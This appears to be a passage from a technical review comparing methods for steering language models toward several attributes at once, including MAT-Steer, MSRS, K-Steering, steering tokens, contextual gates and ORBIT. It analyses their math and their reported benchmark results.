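Ordinary orthogonalization can therefore create the cross-effect it is meant to remove. If a and b are the readouts in the example, the steering vectors are (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). Their cosine is −0.6, yet neither changes the other's readout. Gram–Schmidt turns the second steering vector into (0.8, −0.4), which is orthogonal to the first. Adding this new vector still raises its own readout by 2, but it now also raises the first vector's readout by 1.2.

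Park and colleagues tested their inner product on 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal, while related concepts, such as verb forms or pairs of languages, overlapped more. Adding the "male to female" steering vector to the final activation for the text "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. Across several such texts, the same vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the log-odds of "King" over "king".

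Near-orthogonality under this inner product is weak evidence that a model represents concepts separately. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found that the covariance formula makes almost everything nearly orthogonal, including words for joy and sadness, categories of random words, and concepts in a model with untrained token vectors. The post argues that an inner product that makes opposites look unrelated is a poor tool for studying models. But its tests measure the angles between concepts, so they don't refute Park and colleagues' steering results.

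A larger obstacle for steering vectors is that Park and colleagues developed the method for the end of the model, where activations turn directly into token probabilities, and didn't extend it to the middle layers, where most steering takes place. The method also needs pairs of single tokens that differ in just one concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes this requirement as a limitation, and no obvious pair of tokens differs only in truthfulness or sycophancy. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the framework to languages, for which translations supply natural pairs.

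For other traits, a researcher would have to estimate the readout from activations, as Ong and colleagues did with their probes. The researcher could then remove from each steering vector the component that changes the other trait's probe reading, without removing the overlap between the steering vectors themselves. This could work only as well as the probes predict behavior, and the probe-based forecasts matched the measured side effects only loosely.

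## Learning the vectors and their combination together

A difference-in-means vector is computed from a single contrast, without accounting for how a second vector will change the same activation. Orthogonalization corrects for this only afterward, and only where the vectors overlap. The alternative is to apply all the vectors together during training and adjust them until their combined effect is right. In the two-dimensional example, cancellation left the "concise" and "expert" vectors each 3 units short. A training loss computed on their sum would include both shortfalls, and training could lengthen or rotate either vector to correct them.

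### MAT-Steer: one gate and one vector per attribute

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, gave each attribute a vector and a gate, a function that decides for each token how strongly to apply the vector. Their method, MAT-Steer, trains all the vectors and gates together at one layer. For an activation h, the gate for attribute t and the steered activation are

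gₜ(h) = σ(wₜ · h + bₜ)

h′ = h + Σ gₜ(h) θₜ

Here θₜ is the steering vector, wₜ and bₜ are learned weights, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gate near 1 adds the whole vector, and a gate near 0 leaves the token almost unchanged. MAT-Steer then rescales h′ to the length of h, so steering changes only the activation's direction.

The training data are desirable and undesirable responses for each attribute, such as truthful and untruthful answers. The main term of the loss steers the undesirable activations and compares them with the desirable ones:

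L_align = Σₜ ‖mean of φ(h), desirable − mean of φ(h′), undesirable‖²

For this term, Nguyen and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, in which φ turns each activation into so many features that their averages capture the whole distribution. If φ(h) were just h, the term would compare only the average activations, and it could reach zero even if the steered activations were scattered widely around the right average. The calculation uses only the similarity between pairs of activations, exp(−‖x − y‖²/8), and doesn't require both a desirable and an undesirable answer to the same question.

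Three penalties accompany this term:

- **Desirable examples:** L_pos = Σ gₜ(h)², summed over the desirable examples of attribute t. It discourages steering text that needs none.
- **Sparsity:** L_sparse = Σ gₜ(h), summed over the undesirable examples of attribute t. Its purpose is to let only a few vectors act on each token.
- **Overlap:** L_overlap = Σ cos²(θₜ, θₛ), summed over pairs of different vectors.

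For question answering, the total loss is L_align + 0.9 L_pos + 0.9 L_sparse + 0.1 L_overlap.

The alignment term trains the combination because h′ includes every vector. If the bias vector moves untruthful activations away from truthful ones, the loss rises. But each example has a label for only one attribute, so no training example targets both greater truthfulness and less bias in the same answer. The overlap penalty is soft, so two vectors can keep an overlap that improves alignment, whereas orthogonalization would remove it.

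The published sparsity formula doesn't fit its purpose. It penalizes each gate only on examples that are undesirable for that gate's own attribute, which is where the gate should open. It doesn't penalize the toxicity gate for opening on an untruthful answer. Training can also shrink the penalty by roughly halving a gate's output and doubling its vector, which leaves the steering about the same.

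### What the penalties contribute

Nguyen and colleagues tested MAT-Steer on three multiple-choice datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Toxigen (toxic statements), and BBQ (social bias). The table shows accuracy in percent on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Examples in the prompt | 55.3 | 51.3 | 56.5 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
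| LITO, an earlier steering method | 58.6 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

MAT-Steer was also trained on HelpSteer, a set of responses with human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In 55.8% of comparisons with LITO, GPT-4o gave MAT-Steer's response a higher average score across the five qualities.

To test each part of the method, the team added the penalties to the alignment term one at a time, then removed each part from the full method. The alignment term alone raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 3.91 points.

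| Part | Gain when added to alignment alone | Loss when removed from the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on desirable examples | 1.66 | 4.57 |
| Sparsity penalty | 2.91 | 3.86 |
| Overlap penalty | 0.55 | 2.25 |
| Rescaling to the original length | not tested | 2.06 |

The overlap penalty contributed the least of the three, so deciding where to steer seems to matter more here than the angles between the vectors. However, these tests don't show whether any penalty reduces interference, because they cover only TruthfulQA, not the other two datasets, and don't include scores from each vector trained alone.

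Another experiment added a fourth dataset, OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, and measured how much accuracy fell on the original three. The average drop was 0.32 points for MAT-Steer, 1.12 for LITO and 2.74 for fine-tuning. The gates also distinguished between attributes. On 100 toxic sentences, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the other gates 0.14. On 100 neutral sentences, the toxicity gate averaged 0.08 and the others 0.12.

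### MSRS: shared and separate directions

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave each attribute several directions of its own and added a set of directions that all the attributes share. Their method, MSRS, builds on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which edits an activation only along a few learned directions:

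h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are orthogonal directions of length 1. Rh gives the current coordinates of the activation h along them, and Wh + b gives the target coordinates. ReFT therefore sets the coordinates instead of adding a fixed vector. Ogasawara and colleagues similarly set coordinates, but ReFT's targets depend on the activation. MSRS multiplies the change in each coordinate by a weight between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from h.

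Training has three stages:

1. Average the activations for each attribute's examples, then use singular value decomposition to find the main directions among these averages. Keep the fewest directions whose singular values make up 60% of the total. These are the shared directions.
2. Take the attributes in turn. Remove from each one's activations the shared directions and any that already belong to an earlier attribute, then keep the main directions of what remains.
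3. Train R, W, b and the weighting network to make the model give the right answers. Two penalties keep R close to the chosen directions and discourage the network from using another attribute's directions.

MAT-Steer's loss compares activations at the steered layer, while the main loss in MSRS depends on the model's output. Training with MSRS can therefore correct for how later layers change the combination.

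The first stage may not find what the attributes share. It uses plain averages instead of differences, so the averages include everything the texts have in common. If two averages have equal length and a cosine of 0.9, the direction halfway between them accounts for 81% of the sum of the singular values. That single direction becomes the whole shared set, even if it has little to do with either attribute. The second stage also depends on the order of the attributes, as Gram–Schmidt does.

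Jiang and colleagues compared MSRS with training all the attributes in one undivided set of directions. On Llama-3-8B, the undivided version lowered the score for refusing harmful requests from 49.1% to 45.1%, while MSRS raised it to 52.9%. On BBQ, both versions scored 63.7%. The undivided version's scores are identical to those of ReFT, which also lacks the weighting network, so the division into separate directions may not account for all of MSRS's advantage.

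In their most useful experiment, they trained the same attributes alone and in larger sets. For each attribute and set size, they drew five random sets from ten attributes and trained each set jointly. The table gives the results for four of the ten attributes, in percent.

| Attributes trained together | TruthfulQA | BBQ | Following instructions | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
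| None (unsteered) | 36.6 | 60.8 | 12 | 49.1 |
| 1 | 43.5 | 64.8 | 35 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 43.1 | 64.6 | 36 | 53.0 |
| 4 | 40.5 | 63.0 | 33 | 53.0 |
| 7 | 38.5 | 62.3 | 14 | 51.1 |
| 10 | 36.9 | 59.2 | 8 | 50.3 |

Pairs of attributes kept almost all of the benefit, but sets of ten lost nearly all of it, and two of the four scores fell below the unsteered level. Joint training evidently delays interference but doesn't eliminate it. Jiang and colleagues say this happens because stronger attributes dominate the shared directions. Crowding is another possible cause, because the number of directions rose only from 4 to 24 as the number of attributes rose from 1 to 10.

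### Papers that start from different scores

When Ogasawara and colleagues compared their orthogonalization method with MAT-Steer, they couldn't fully reproduce its data split or adapt its code, so they quoted its published results. Their own unsteered scores were much higher, especially on Toxigen.

| Source of unsteered scores | Model | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
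| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 51.2 | 50.0 | 53.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B Instruct | 45.6 | not tested | 60.8 |
| Ogasawara and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 63.0 | 89.0 | 59.5 |

The choice of model can't explain the gap on Toxigen, because the chat version also scored only 50.0% in the MAT-Steer experiments. The questions probably explain more. Ogasawara and colleagues turned all three datasets into questions with two options. For Toxigen, they paired a text that people had rated clearly benign with one rated clearly toxic and discarded everything in between, which makes the choice easy. On TruthfulQA, they counted how often the model chose a true answer over a false one, while Nguyen and colleagues measured the share of probability it assigned to all the true answers. But Ogasawara and colleagues report using the same scoring code and getting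 high scores on several data splits, so the cause remains uncertain.

Comparing gains instead of scores doesn't solve the problem, because which method looks better depends on how the gain is measured. On Toxigen, MAT-Steer gained 9.5 points (from 48.1% to 57.6%), which removed 18% of the errors. Ogasawara and colleagues' full method gained only 6.0 points (from 89.0% to 95.0%) but removed 55% of the errors. Their unsteered model also scored 31 points higher than the model steered with MAT-Steer, so the two tests are hardly measuring the same thing.

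Methods can be ranked with confidence only if they were tested in the same setup. Jiang and colleagues reran MAT-Steer on Llama-3-8B and found gains of 4.0 points on TruthfulQA and 1.4 on BBQ, while the original paper reported 12.0 and 8.5. On Mistral-7B, MAT-Steer gained 11.8 points on TruthfulQA but only 1.7 on BBQ. Such reruns can also mislead, because a team may tune a competitor's method less carefully than its own.

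### K-Steering: following a classifier's gradient

In TruthfulQA and BBQ, each question tests one attribute, so good scores on both don't show that a single response can combine two attributes. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Beyond Linear Steering* and built two datasets in which any question can be answered with any combination of the dataset's attributes. ToneBank has 1,184 questions and six tones, such as "expert" and "casual". DebateMix has 978 questions and ten rhetorical styles, such as moral framing and argument by analogy.

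Their method, K-Steering, has no stored steering vectors. It trains a small neural network with two hidden layers to recognize from an activation which tone a response has. The network outputs a score, or logit, for each tone. During generation, the method computes a loss from these logits and moves the activation in the direction that lowers it:

L = (mean logit of the tones to avoid) − (mean logit of the tones to add)

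h′ = h − α∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The update can be repeated in smaller steps, with a new gradient each time.

If the classifier were linear, with a weight vector w for each tone, the step toward two tones would be α(w₁ + w₂)/2 for every activation, which is ordinary addition of fixed vectors. With a nonlinear classifier, the direction depends on the activation, but a single step toward "expert" and "concise" is still the mean of the two separate steps, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The first tone can change the direction for the second only when steps are repeated.

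The main comparison used a single step. Each training response also has only one tone label, so K-Steering learns nothing directly about combinations. For the same reason, a user can request any combination of the trained tones without retraining the classifier.

Oozeer and colleagues applied a separate classifier to the model's final layer and scored each method by how much it raised the classifier's probability for the requested tones or styles. The table shows their results averaged over five model-dataset pairs.

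| Method | One attribute | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of difference-in-means vectors | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Mean of vectors found without labels | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| K-Steering | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

K-Steering did best on average, although the mean of difference-in-means vectors beat it for two tones on Mistral. The scores decline from left to right partly because the classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so the average can't exceed 1/2 for two attributes or 1/3 for three.

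The generated text supports K-Steering less strongly than the classifier scores do. For each of 15 conditions, the team picked the combination on which the classifier most favored K-Steering over the mean of difference-in-means vectors, then had GPT-4o-mini rate the responses. K-Steering got the higher rating in 10 of the 15 conditions, but it lost in three of the five with three attributes, even though the selection favored it.

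Taking more steps or steering at all layers didn't clearly help. In tests of adding one style while removing another, K-Steering and difference-in-means vectors applied at all layers both reached about 0.8 out of 1 on several pairs of styles, and neither method was consistently better.

### Tokens for behaviors and a token for combining them

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) moved the intervention from the residual stream to the input. They trained a new token for each behavior, such as answering in French or using 10 to 50 words, and placed it after the prompt. Unlike a steering vector, a steering token passes through every layer with the text, so attention can combine it with other tokens.

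The model's own weights never change. Training has two stages:

1. **Behavior tokens.** One copy of the model receives a prompt with a written instruction. A second copy receives the same prompt with the new token in place of the instruction. Training adjusts the token until the second copy's probabilities for each next token match the first's.
2. **A combination token.** The first copy now receives two instructions, and the second receives a behavior token, the combination token and another behavior token. Training adjusts only the combination token. A penalty discourages it from overlapping with the behavior tokens.

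The team used 15 behaviors that a script can check, covering language, length, capitalization and number of sentences. Each behavior got its own token, but the second stage used only pairs drawn from 11 of them. The team held out the other four to test whether the combination token works with behaviors it wasn't trained on. Every combination of three was also new. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied every requirement, in percent.

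| Method | Two trained behaviors | Two, at least one held out | Three trained behaviors | Three, at least one held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Behavior tokens alone | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| With the combination token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Combination token and instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

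For three behaviors with at least one held out, the combination token raised accuracy by 26 points over the same behavior tokens without it. This is good evidence that a model can learn a way of combining attributes that carries over to new combinations. Held-out combinations are also harder because the behaviors can conflict. For example, German capitalizes all nouns, which conflicts with the rules for title case.

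The advantage over written instructions is less general. Averaged over seven models, pairs with a held-out behavior succeeded 61.4% of the time with tokens and 60.7% with instructions. For three behaviors, the rates were 39.5% and 38.3%. Similar results are expected, since the tokens learned to imitate instructions. Using tokens and instructions together raised success to 65.8% for pairs and 45.5% for three behaviors.

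The near-zero scores for difference-in-means vectors are weak evidence about whether vectors can combine. A judge rated the steered responses 1.1 out of 5 for quality, and Radevski and colleagues describe the output as broken, so the steering may have been too strong. Kang and colleagues had steered language and length at the same time using only vectors, and obtained usable text.

The order of tokens also matters, a problem that adding vectors at one layer doesn't have. With three behaviors, the best and worst orders differed by an average of 25.5 percentage points, compared with 18.1 for written instructions.

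The evidence for the overlap penalty is mixed. On Qwen3-4B, pairs with a held-out behavior succeeded 67.6% of the time without the penalty and 69.1% at the chosen weight of 0.5, but only 65.0% at 0.25 and 63.9% at 1. The penalty helped much more when training started from the word "and" instead of a vector of zeros, raising accuracy from 55.2% to 70.8%.

### What each method costs

| Method | Training data | To add an attribute | Extra work during generation | Tested on combinations absent from training |
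|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAT-Steer | About 400 rated responses per attribute on HelpSteer | Retrain all vectors and gates | One gate and one addition per attribute | No |
| MSRS | About 500 examples per attribute | Find new directions and retrain | A small network and a low-rank edit | No |
| K-Steering | Responses in each tone, from a pool of about 1,000 questions | Retrain the classifier | A forward and a backward pass through the classifier at each step | Yes, up to three attributes |
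| Steering tokens | Generated answers to 50,000 prompts per behavior | Train one token | A few more input tokens | Yes, up to three in the main tests |

All four methods add little computation during generation. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, one K-Steering step takes about 2.2 million multiplications per token. That is several hundred times as many operations as adding a vector, but only about 0.03% of the roughly 8 billion multiplications an 8-billion-parameter model already performs per token. Measured delays are larger than these counts suggest. Jiang and colleagues timed Llama-3-8B at 102 milliseconds per token without steering, 111 with a difference-in-means vector and 120 with MSRS.

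Tuning the steering strength can take more compute than the steering itself. K-Steering needs no retraining for a new combination, but Oozeer and colleagues searched for a separate strength for each one, testing 12 values with 20 responses each. Six tones allow 41 combinations of up to three, so tuning them all takes 9,840 responses for each layer considered. Training takes less compute for MSRS, which needed about half an hour on one graphics processor for three attributes, plus about 15 minutes to find the directions.

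The methods differ most in how they handle a new attribute. Ghasemi and colleagues, who compare K-Steering with their own rotation method, point out that K-Steering's classifier needs retraining whenever the set of attributes changes. Radevski and colleagues similarly object that MAT-Steer's overlap penalty requires all the behaviors to be known in advance. A developer could instead freeze the old vectors and gates and train only the new ones. That would take less computation, but the old gates might open on the new attribute's examples, and training could no longer correct them.

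## Adjusting each vector's strength during generation

A fixed coefficient applies the same push at every token, even when the text already shows the attribute. If the vectors partly oppose each other, an unneeded push also weakens the effect of the others. In the earlier two-dimensional example, adding "concise" and "expert" with coefficients of 5 moves the activation only 2 units along each. Suppose the activation already extends 6 units toward "concise". Adding only "expert" then moves it the full 5 units toward "expert" and still leaves it 3 units toward "concise". With orthogonal vectors, an unneeded push doesn't weaken the other one, but it still moves the activation farther overall.

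MAT-Steer uses gates to adjust strengths token by token, but it requires training the vectors too. PERSONA, by Feng and colleagues, predicts its coefficients from the conversation. The methods below keep the attribute directions fixed and change only how strongly, or when, each one is applied.

### Strength from the change in predictions

Dynamic Activation Composition is an early method for steering several attributes, introduced by Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*. They steered Mistral 7B toward a particular language, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal style. They applied difference-in-means vectors to the output of every attention head, with a separate vector for each position in the answer.

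The first experiments tested three simple schedules on one attribute at a time. Steering just the first token worked only for safe and formal answers, which the model gives by default. One answer steered toward Italian this way began with "Due", Italian for "two", and continued in English as "Due to the arid climate". Steering every token equally was effective, but a coefficient of 4 produced nonsense made of Italian words. Lowering the strength steadily to zero over the answer kept most of the effect and did less damage. No single strength suited every attribute. A coefficient of 1 was enough for Italian, French, Spanish and safe answers, while Chinese and unsafe answers needed more. Steering toward formal or informal style hurt fluency even at low strengths.

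Dynamic Activation Composition therefore calculates a new coefficient for each attribute at every token:

1. Predict the next token twice, once without steering and once with the attribute's vector at a coefficient of 2.
2. Keep the most likely tokens from each prediction, up to a total probability of about one half, and rescale both predictions over the combined set.
3. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, Σ p log(p/q), where p is a token's unsteered probability and q its steered one.
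4. Use the result as the coefficient, up to a maximum of 2.

Suppose the next word can only be one English word or one Italian word. If steering lowers the English word's probability from 90% to 10% and raises the Italian word's from 10% to 90%, the coefficient is 1.76. Once the answer is well under way in Italian, the model favors the same Italian word with or without steering, and the coefficient falls to 0.

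Scalena and colleagues combined each language with unsafe or informal answers. In most cases, their method gave the best balance between showing both attributes and staying fluent. The coefficients dropped sharply after the first few tokens, so even the steadily falling schedule had probably steered too strongly midway through an answer. Putting examples in the prompt worked less well. The model copied the examples' language but mostly not their unsafe or informal content.

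The divergence measures how much steering would change the next-token prediction, which isn't quite the same as how much steering is needed. A vector that badly degrades the text at a coefficient of 2 also changes the prediction a lot, so it gets a high coefficient. The method also compares each attribute's vector with the unsteered model, so it doesn't account for the other vector's effect. The evidence comes from a single model.

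### Gates trained on the combination

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, address the second problem by training the strengths while all the vectors are active. Each attribute has a fixed difference-in-means direction d of length 1 at every layer, and a gate that computes its strength from the current activation:

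α = w · h + b

h′ = h + Σ αd, summed over the attributes

Training changes only w and b. Unlike MAT-Steer's gates, these can be negative, so a gate can subtract its vector.

Fitting a gate takes few examples. Gurgurov and colleagues used 60 for training and 20 for validation, and trained the gate for 32 steps to raise the probability of answers that show the attribute. The directions needed 900 examples on each side. They added a penalty to keep each gate near the best constant strength, because gates trained without it tended to stay almost shut. To combine attributes, they started from the separately trained gates and then trained them together.

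The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and every pairing of nine languages with 14 behaviors, such as formal, informal, humorous, truthful and toxic. The score is the harmonic mean of the attribute scores and, for most attributes, a relevance score.

| Method | Single attributes | All pairs | Pairs with English | Pairs with Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 80.3 | 72.4 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
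| Constant strengths | 74.8 | 49.6 | 70.6 | 26.5 |
| Gates trained separately | 84.1 | 64.8 | 71.2 | 57.7 |
| Second gate trained with the first frozen | – | 78.3 | 81.8 | 74.2 |
| Gates trained together | – | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.7 |
| K-Steering | – | 43.2 | 50.8 | 33.7 |
| ORBIT | – | 48.2 | 77.9 | 22.4 |

Separately trained gates beat constant strengths but fell behind a prompt once they were combined. Each gate had been trained on activations that no other vector had shifted. Training the gates together removed most of this drop in performance, and the jointly trained gates still scored at least 80 on every model when steering three attributes.

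The table doesn't show how much of this success depends on adjusting the strength to each token. The team tuned the constant strengths for one attribute at a time and used the same value at every layer, but trained the joint gates on the combination and let them differ between layers. A fairer control would keep b and set w to zero, training one constant strength per attribute and layer on the same 60 examples with both vectors active. Constant strengths can also do better than they did here, since Kang and colleagues got usable results by adding each vector only at a well-chosen layer.

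Gates' lead over prompting depends partly on requests that models refuse. Among single attributes, prompting scored 8.4 for complying with harmful requests, compared with 90.5 for gates, and 15.4 for toxic text, compared with 61.0. Without these two attributes, prompts average 86.8 and gates 84.8. Gates also did poorly on informality, scoring 15.4, compared with 48.1 for a constant strength.

Each set of joint gates is specific to one combination of vectors, so covering all 126 pairs takes 126 short rounds of joint training. Scores on two Llama models were 9 and 11 points lower when joint training started from random values instead of separately trained gates.

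The gates did much less damage to general knowledge than constant strengths did. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, two unsteered Llama models averaged 70.7% accuracy. Steering with pairs of attributes lowered the average to 63.9% with joint gates and 41.6% with constant strengths. With three attributes, the averages were 61.2% and 39.2%.

### Inside the gated model

Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that gates work because they keep the model's computation close to what a prompt would produce. For each combination of attributes, they compared the steered model's activations with those of a model prompted for the same attributes. Constant strengths widened the average gap along the steering directions from 8.9 units without steering to 10.6, while joint gates narrowed it to 4.4. The gates also came closest to the prompted model in the word predictions implied by the last five layers.

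This closeness may result from success rather than cause it. The measurements come from the tokens each model generates. If a prompt and a gate both produce German text, the activations under each will be similar because the text is similar, while a constant vector that fails to produce German will give different activations because its text is different. Comparing activations on identical text would remove this effect.

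On Llama-3.1-8B, joint training also raised the average product of the two gates' strengths, ignoring sign, from 0.08 to 0.46, so low strengths don't explain why these gates work. The share of cases in which the two strengths had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%, so the steering usually added one vector while subtracting the other.

With joint gates, the combined movement was also longer relative to the sum of the separate strengths, at 79% compared with 74% for constant strengths. Gurgurov and colleagues interpret a higher ratio as less cancellation, but unequal strengths also raise it. For two orthogonal vectors, the ratio is 1/√2 (71%) when the strengths are equal and √10/4 (79%) when they are 3 and 1.

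### ORBIT: one rotation for all the attributes

ORBIT, the rotation method from Ghasemi and colleagues, needs no training. It works on the rescaled copy of the residual stream that enters each attention and feed-forward step, at every layer:

1. **Build a shared subspace.** For each attribute, take the difference-in-means direction u, scaled to length 1, and a second direction along which the individual pairs of examples vary most. Find a set of perpendicular axes that spans these directions for all K attributes. The subspace has at most 2K dimensions.
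2. **Compute the gates.** Project the activation onto each attribute's direction, s = h · u, and set the gate to g = max(0, −s). An activation that already points toward the attribute gets a gate of 0.
3. **Choose a target.** Add up the directions, each multiplied by its gate, and rescale the sum to length 1. If every gate is 0, leave the token unchanged.
4. **Redirect.** Split the activation into the part inside the subspace and the rest. Replace the inside part with a vector of the same length that points at the target, and put the rest back.
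5. **Boost, if wanted.** Add each attribute's difference-in-means vector, multiplied by its gate and by one overall coefficient.

Without the boost, the activation keeps its length. Suppose "concise" is again (1, 0), "expert" is (−0.6, 0.8), the plane is the shared subspace, and the activation starts at (−1, −2). Both projections are −1, so both gates are 1. The directions sum to (0.4, 0.8), and redirecting the activation along that sum gives (1, 2). Both projections are now +1, although the vectors oppose each other.

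The result is worse when only one attribute needs strengthening. The gates protect a token only when all the attributes are already present. For the activation (−1, 2), the projections are −1 for "concise" and 2.2 for "expert", so only the "concise" gate opens. The target is (1, 0), and the redirected activation is (2.24, 0). The projection onto "expert" falls from 2.2 to −1.34, although that attribute needed no strengthening. If the two directions were orthogonal, the redirection would still reduce that projection to zero.

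The zero threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. If projections averaged 8 for text with an attribute and 5 for text without it, the gate would stay shut for both. Methods that set an activation's level, such as the one from Ogasawara and colleagues, avoid this problem by measuring both averages.

### ORBIT's gains with one, two and three attributes

Ghasemi and colleagues tested five conversational tones and five personality traits on three models. The table shows the geometric gain, which is positive only if every requested attribute improves.

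| Model and attributes | ORBIT: one | Two | Three | Addition: one | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tones | 2.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 2.52 | 0.44 | −0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, traits | 4.36 | 2.32 | 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tones | 3.30 | 1.42 | 0.59 | 3.31 | 1.18 | −0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, traits | 3.13 | 1.29 | 0.61 | 2.84 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tones | 2.94 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 2.54 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
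| Llama-3.1-8B, traits | 2.52 | 1.67 | 1.22 | 1.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

ORBIT beat addition in 17 of the 18 comparisons, but its gain fell steeply as attributes were added. With three tones on the smallest model, the gain nearly disappeared, and the weakest tone lost 0.99 points, the same as under addition. Some of the decline comes from the measure itself. If each attribute had an independent 80% chance of improving, all three would improve only 51% of the time.

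The sizes of these gains are less reliable than their order. For a single attribute, the geometric gain should equal the change in the judge's score. On the smallest model, ORBIT raised trait scores from 1.43 to 3.99, a change of 2.56, yet the reported gain is 4.36. The paper's other measure of balance, the share of requested attributes that improved, is also reported inconsistently. For pairs of traits on this model, ORBIT's share is 81% in the appendix table but 57% in the text, and addition's is 42% in the table but 32% in the text.

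Most of the improvement may come from the boost, which is ordinary addition with a gate, rather than from rotation. In a test that varied the boost for pairs of traits on Qwen, the unsteered score was 2.13. Rotation alone raised it to 2.43, and adding a boost of 1 raised it to 3.51, so the boost contributed more than three quarters of the gain on this model. Rotation also reduced coherence more than the boost did. Coherence fell from 92.9 to 86.2 with rotation alone, then to 82.2 with the boost added. The paper doesn't test the boost without rotation, which would show whether rotation is needed.

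The shared subspace seems to help compared with simpler ways of combining rotations. For empathy and sycophancy on the smallest model, Ghasemi and colleagues tried rotating toward each attribute separately and adding the changes, and rotating toward one and then the other. Sycophancy stayed at about 2 out of 10 in every version of these simpler methods, while ORBIT reached 3.44 and also scored highest on empathy. However, the scores appear to be averages over only 16 answers.

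For larger combinations, ORBIT scored 5.16 with four tones and 4.90 with five, while addition scored 4.64 and 4.58. These results are hard to interpret because the comparison gives no unsteered scores. The same model averaged 5.16 without steering when the judge rated three tones, so with five tones, both methods may have done no better than the unsteered model.

### Comparisons with learned methods

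For pairs of traits on Llama-3.1-8B, Ghasemi and colleagues report a score of 3.08 with ORBIT, 1.51 with MAT-Steer and 1.42 without steering. They also compared ORBIT with MAT-Steer and MSRS on making answers more helpful, more coherent and shorter. ORBIT without its boost left helpfulness about the same and slightly improved the other two. The two learned methods, MAT-Steer and MSRS, scored worse than the unsteered model on all three.

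When a method built for a task does worse than no steering, poor tuning is a likely cause. Gurgurov and colleagues also tried to reproduce MAT-Steer and found that the second attribute often had little visible effect. They say this is because the method's several training objectives are hard to balance, and they don't conclude that it fails in general.

When Gurgurov and colleagues tested ORBIT on pairs, it averaged 48.2, slightly below constant strengths. Its results differed greatly between target languages. It scored 77.9 for English, compared with 70.6 for constant strengths, but only 22.4 for Arabic. ORBIT's original tests covered tones and traits but not changes of language, which it may handle badly.

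### Timing in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with entirely masked or scrambled text and refines all the positions together over dozens or hundreds of steps, instead of writing from left to right. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) determines when each attribute takes shape during this process and concentrates the steering in those steps.

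The experiments tested steering of sentiment, topic and style in four models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. For each attribute, a sparse autoencoder was used to find 20 features per layer that distinguish text with the attribute from text without it. On one of the small models, MDLM, the topic features had completed half their growth after 2% of the generation steps, while the sentiment features took 23%. On Dream, a model with 7 billion parameters, all three attributes formed in the last quarter of the steps.

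The schedule divides the process into blocks of steps and measures the share f of the features' total growth that happens in each. The steering strength in a block is then proportional to

f / (largest f in any block)

On MDLM, 71% of the growth for topic happens in the first of eight blocks, so that block gets the full strength. If the remaining 29% were spread equally over the other seven blocks, each would have about 4% of the growth and get about 6% of the full strength.

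Varying the strength could produce a larger effect for the same total damage. Suppose a push αₜ at step t produces an effect sₜαₜ and does damage ½cₜαₜ². For a fixed total damage, the total effect is largest when αₜ is proportional to sₜ/cₜ. If the damage per push is the same in every block and only one of eight blocks has any effect, this schedule achieves √8, or about 2.8, times the effect of constant steering. In the topic example, it achieves about twice the effect. When the effect is spread evenly across blocks, it has no advantage over constant steering.

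The table shows the averages for combinations of two or three attributes. Control is a classifier's average confidence that the requested attributes are present, and a judge rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Model | Control, constant | Control, timed | Fluency, constant | Fluency, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 75.8% | 78.0% | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| SEDD | 89.7% | 88.6% | 1.99 | 2.11 |
| LLaDA | 84.1% | 76.5% | 2.20 | 2.75 |
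| Dream | 95.3% | 95.8% | 1.69 | 1.34 |

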